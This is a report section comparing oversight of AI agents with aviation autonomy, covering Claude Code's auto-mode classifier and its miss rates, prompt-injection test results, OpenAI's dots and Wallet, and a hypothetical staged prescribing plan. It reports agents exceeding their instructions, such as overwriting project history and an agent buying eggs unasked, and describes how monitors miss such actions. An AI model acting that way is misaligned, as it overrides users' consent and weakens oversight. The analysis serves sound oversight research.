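### Replacing the click with a classifier

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether the agent may act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

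1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo.
2. The second model, called a classifier, checks everything else. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
3. A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has blocked.
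4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The classifier resembles the filters that engineers put around learned flying software. But a filter that keeps an aircraft above 5,000 feet only has to compare altitudes, while the classifier has to determine what the user agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

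In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. The Pilot's Associate could make much the same mistake when a pilot turned west.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

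Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so programmers with more at stake might be more careful. Still, the result agrees with Rebensky's drone experiment, in which requiring people to confirm every label did little to make them correct the wrong ones.

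Users paid much more attention to plans, which the agent presents before it starts work, and rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people can exercise judgment when requests are infrequent and cover something worth thinking about. This supports having people approve a plan, or a play, instead of each step in it.

Many users had already widened the agent's authority themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A programmer who writes such a rule to stop repeated approval requests may not realise how much it permits. This is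 delegation creep, and nothing published about the CCAs measures it as these coding data do.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so outside tests are useful, although Anthropic arranged the main ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and it then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%.

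Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It compared Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using 720 attempts on each model.

| | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

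OpenAI's automatic review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so this test is a poor measure of how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Independent evidence about what users do is more limited. Anthropic's February study cites a 2025 paper by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. It also cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, in which practitioners reported that the agents they had put into regular use were mostly simple and supervised by people.

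### Agents that shop and send email

Personal agents work through their users' own accounts, so their mistakes can quickly affect other people. Meta launched one called Muse in 2026. OpenAI followed within weeks with Dots, which can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

At the start of 2025, OpenAI set rules for an earlier agent, Operator. The *Operator system card* describes how the company sorted actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to get confirmation before making purchases, sending email or deleting calendar events.

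That February, OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist without asking him first, according to AARP. OpenAI admitted to him that the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation, the NZ Herald reports. Later that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against giving the company's next agent broad access to email without oversight, because a malicious message could trick it (The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*).

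ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system OpenAI introduced for Dots in November 2026, relies less on the agent asking for approval. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the payment network issues the card token that completes a purchase only after the user has reviewed the items and the total and approved the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. Training an agent to ask is like penalising a flying policy for going too low, while withholding the token is more like the filter that stops the policy from doing so.

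Other actions have different rules:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Background research on the dot's own initiative | The dot, using tools that can only read |
| Buying through Wallet | The user approves each purchase |
| Asking a shop for a refund after a price cut | The user approves first, in an example from OpenAI |
| Changing a password | The user alone |
| Actions covered by the user's "Custom Rules" | The user can require approval or forbid them |

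According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), dots go through a separate check before they act, and users can watch, stop or redirect their work. A user could also require approval for every email.

Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to let agents make purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time. In June, Visa similarly expected that people would approve most agent purchases at first and that full trust would take time, according to Fortune (2026).

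A spending limit is easy to understand, but it controls only part of the decision. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." If the columnist had set a $100 weekly grocery limit, it would still have allowed the $31 eggs.

When OpenAI launched Dots in September, they were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. From 18 November, they were available unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Employees still choose which apps to connect and what their dots may do, so the new default gave more people access to the agent but did not determine how much authority it has.

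### A staged plan for prescribing

An institution can also decide in advance how delegation will widen. In a hypothetical case, a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and oversight loosens in stages:

| Stage | What the physician does | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | Consent |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Automatic |
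| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Automatic |

Suppose also that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

The largest change comes after the 100th patient. A physician who reviews a prescription after it is issued can't veto it, because the patient may have already started using the cream. Even if the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. If the first 500 contained none, that limit would fall to about 0.6%.

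A weekly sample protects patients much less than a full review. If the physician checks one prescription in ten, about nine wrong ones will go unchecked for every one the physician catches. That may be tolerable for acne cream but would be much harder to accept for a drug that can cause serious harm.

The plan's great advantage is that everyone knows in advance when oversight will loosen. But reaching the 100th patient doesn't alone show that the AI is ready for the next stage. That depends on how many of the first 100 prescriptions the physician had to correct, and on what the state would do if there were too many corrections.

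### Four ways authority grows

An agent can gain authority by four routes. Some have closer matches in aviation than others.

| Route | AI case | Closest aviation case |
|---|---|---|
| A user changes a setting | Programmers turn on automatic approval | A pilot sets a PACT contract or puts chaff release on automatic |
| A vendor changes a default | Anthropic makes auto mode standard | No documented case |
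| Approval becomes routine | Testers approve planted commands | Simulator volunteers confirm wrong labels, but no published data from operational crews |
| An institution decides on evidence | The hypothetical prescribing plan, if each stage depends on results | The US Air Force fields Auto GCAS after flight tests |

The first match is only partial, because a PACT contract set levels task by task, while a Claude Code user could write a single rule that covered nearly every action the agent could take.

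The closest aviation equivalent of the second route, still hypothetical, would be a replacement mission autonomy package that gives a CCA more freedom under the same orders. With auto mode, the vendor itself made and announced the change, and users who had already chosen a different default could keep it.

Widening delegation is hardest to detect when approval becomes routine, because the settings don't change and the log still records a person's consent to every action.

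Anthropic's decision combined the second route with the fourth, because it collected evidence before it changed the default. But Anthropic judged whether the evidence was good enough for a product it sells. The Air Force, by contrast, would lose its own pilots and aircraft if its decision on Auto GCAS was wrong.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation programs had much more time. Auto GCAS took decades to reach squadrons, while auto mode went from a preview to the default in five months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025 and had withdrawn it by autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. A careful study of one version of an agent may be out of date before it is finished. But developers can collect evidence much faster than test pilots can. Anthropic, for example, checked its classifier against 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

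AI agents are also far more general than aircraft systems. Permission to release chaff covers one action with known consequences, and engineers can certify the equipment that does it. This report's list of six decisions separates displays from weapons partly because different equipment handles them. But permission to run shell commands lets a coding agent both list files and delete a company's database, so Anthropic's classifier has to judge each command by its likely effects.

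The people giving permission differ too. The Army pilots who tested the helicopter associate had trained on it and followed scripted missions. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) recalls setting up a dot with a tap on a phone. It then began sending her observations without further instructions. Millions of people can adopt an agent this way without any institution deciding how much authority it should have.

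Some differences between software and aircraft favour wider delegation to coding agents. Programmers can test code before they use it and restore an earlier version if it fails, whereas an aircraft crash can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. Medicine may not follow the same pattern as coding, because checking a diagnosis may take as much expertise as making one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether other fields will follow software's path, and that the effort of checking could slow the growth of trust.

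### Does the evidence justify wider delegation?

Supporters can argue that agents should be compared with how people actually review their work, not with a perfectly attentive reviewer. On that comparison, auto mode did far better than Anthropic's testers. Anthropic warned in its February study that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and the results with the planted commands strongly support that warning.

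Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The strongest objection concerns volume. In the planted-command test, people let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. Auto mode therefore reduces the number that get through only if agents attempt fewer than

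86.4 ÷ 11 ≈ 7.9

times as many dangerous commands as before. With the 17% miss rate from the earlier test on real cases, the limit falls to about five times. Letting agents run for hours, and running several at once, could use up much of that margin.

Critics can also object to the choice that Anthropic tested, since replacing every request with a classifier isn't the only way to stop constant requests from wearing people down. A developer could ask for approval of only the plan and the few irreversible actions. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people would take such requests more seriously, though nobody has shown that they would catch more dangerous commands.

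The case for wider delegation seems good for reversible work inside a coding project, but Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence is weaker for office work, where an agent may send a message that nobody can take back. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. It had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but it published data only from Claude Code.
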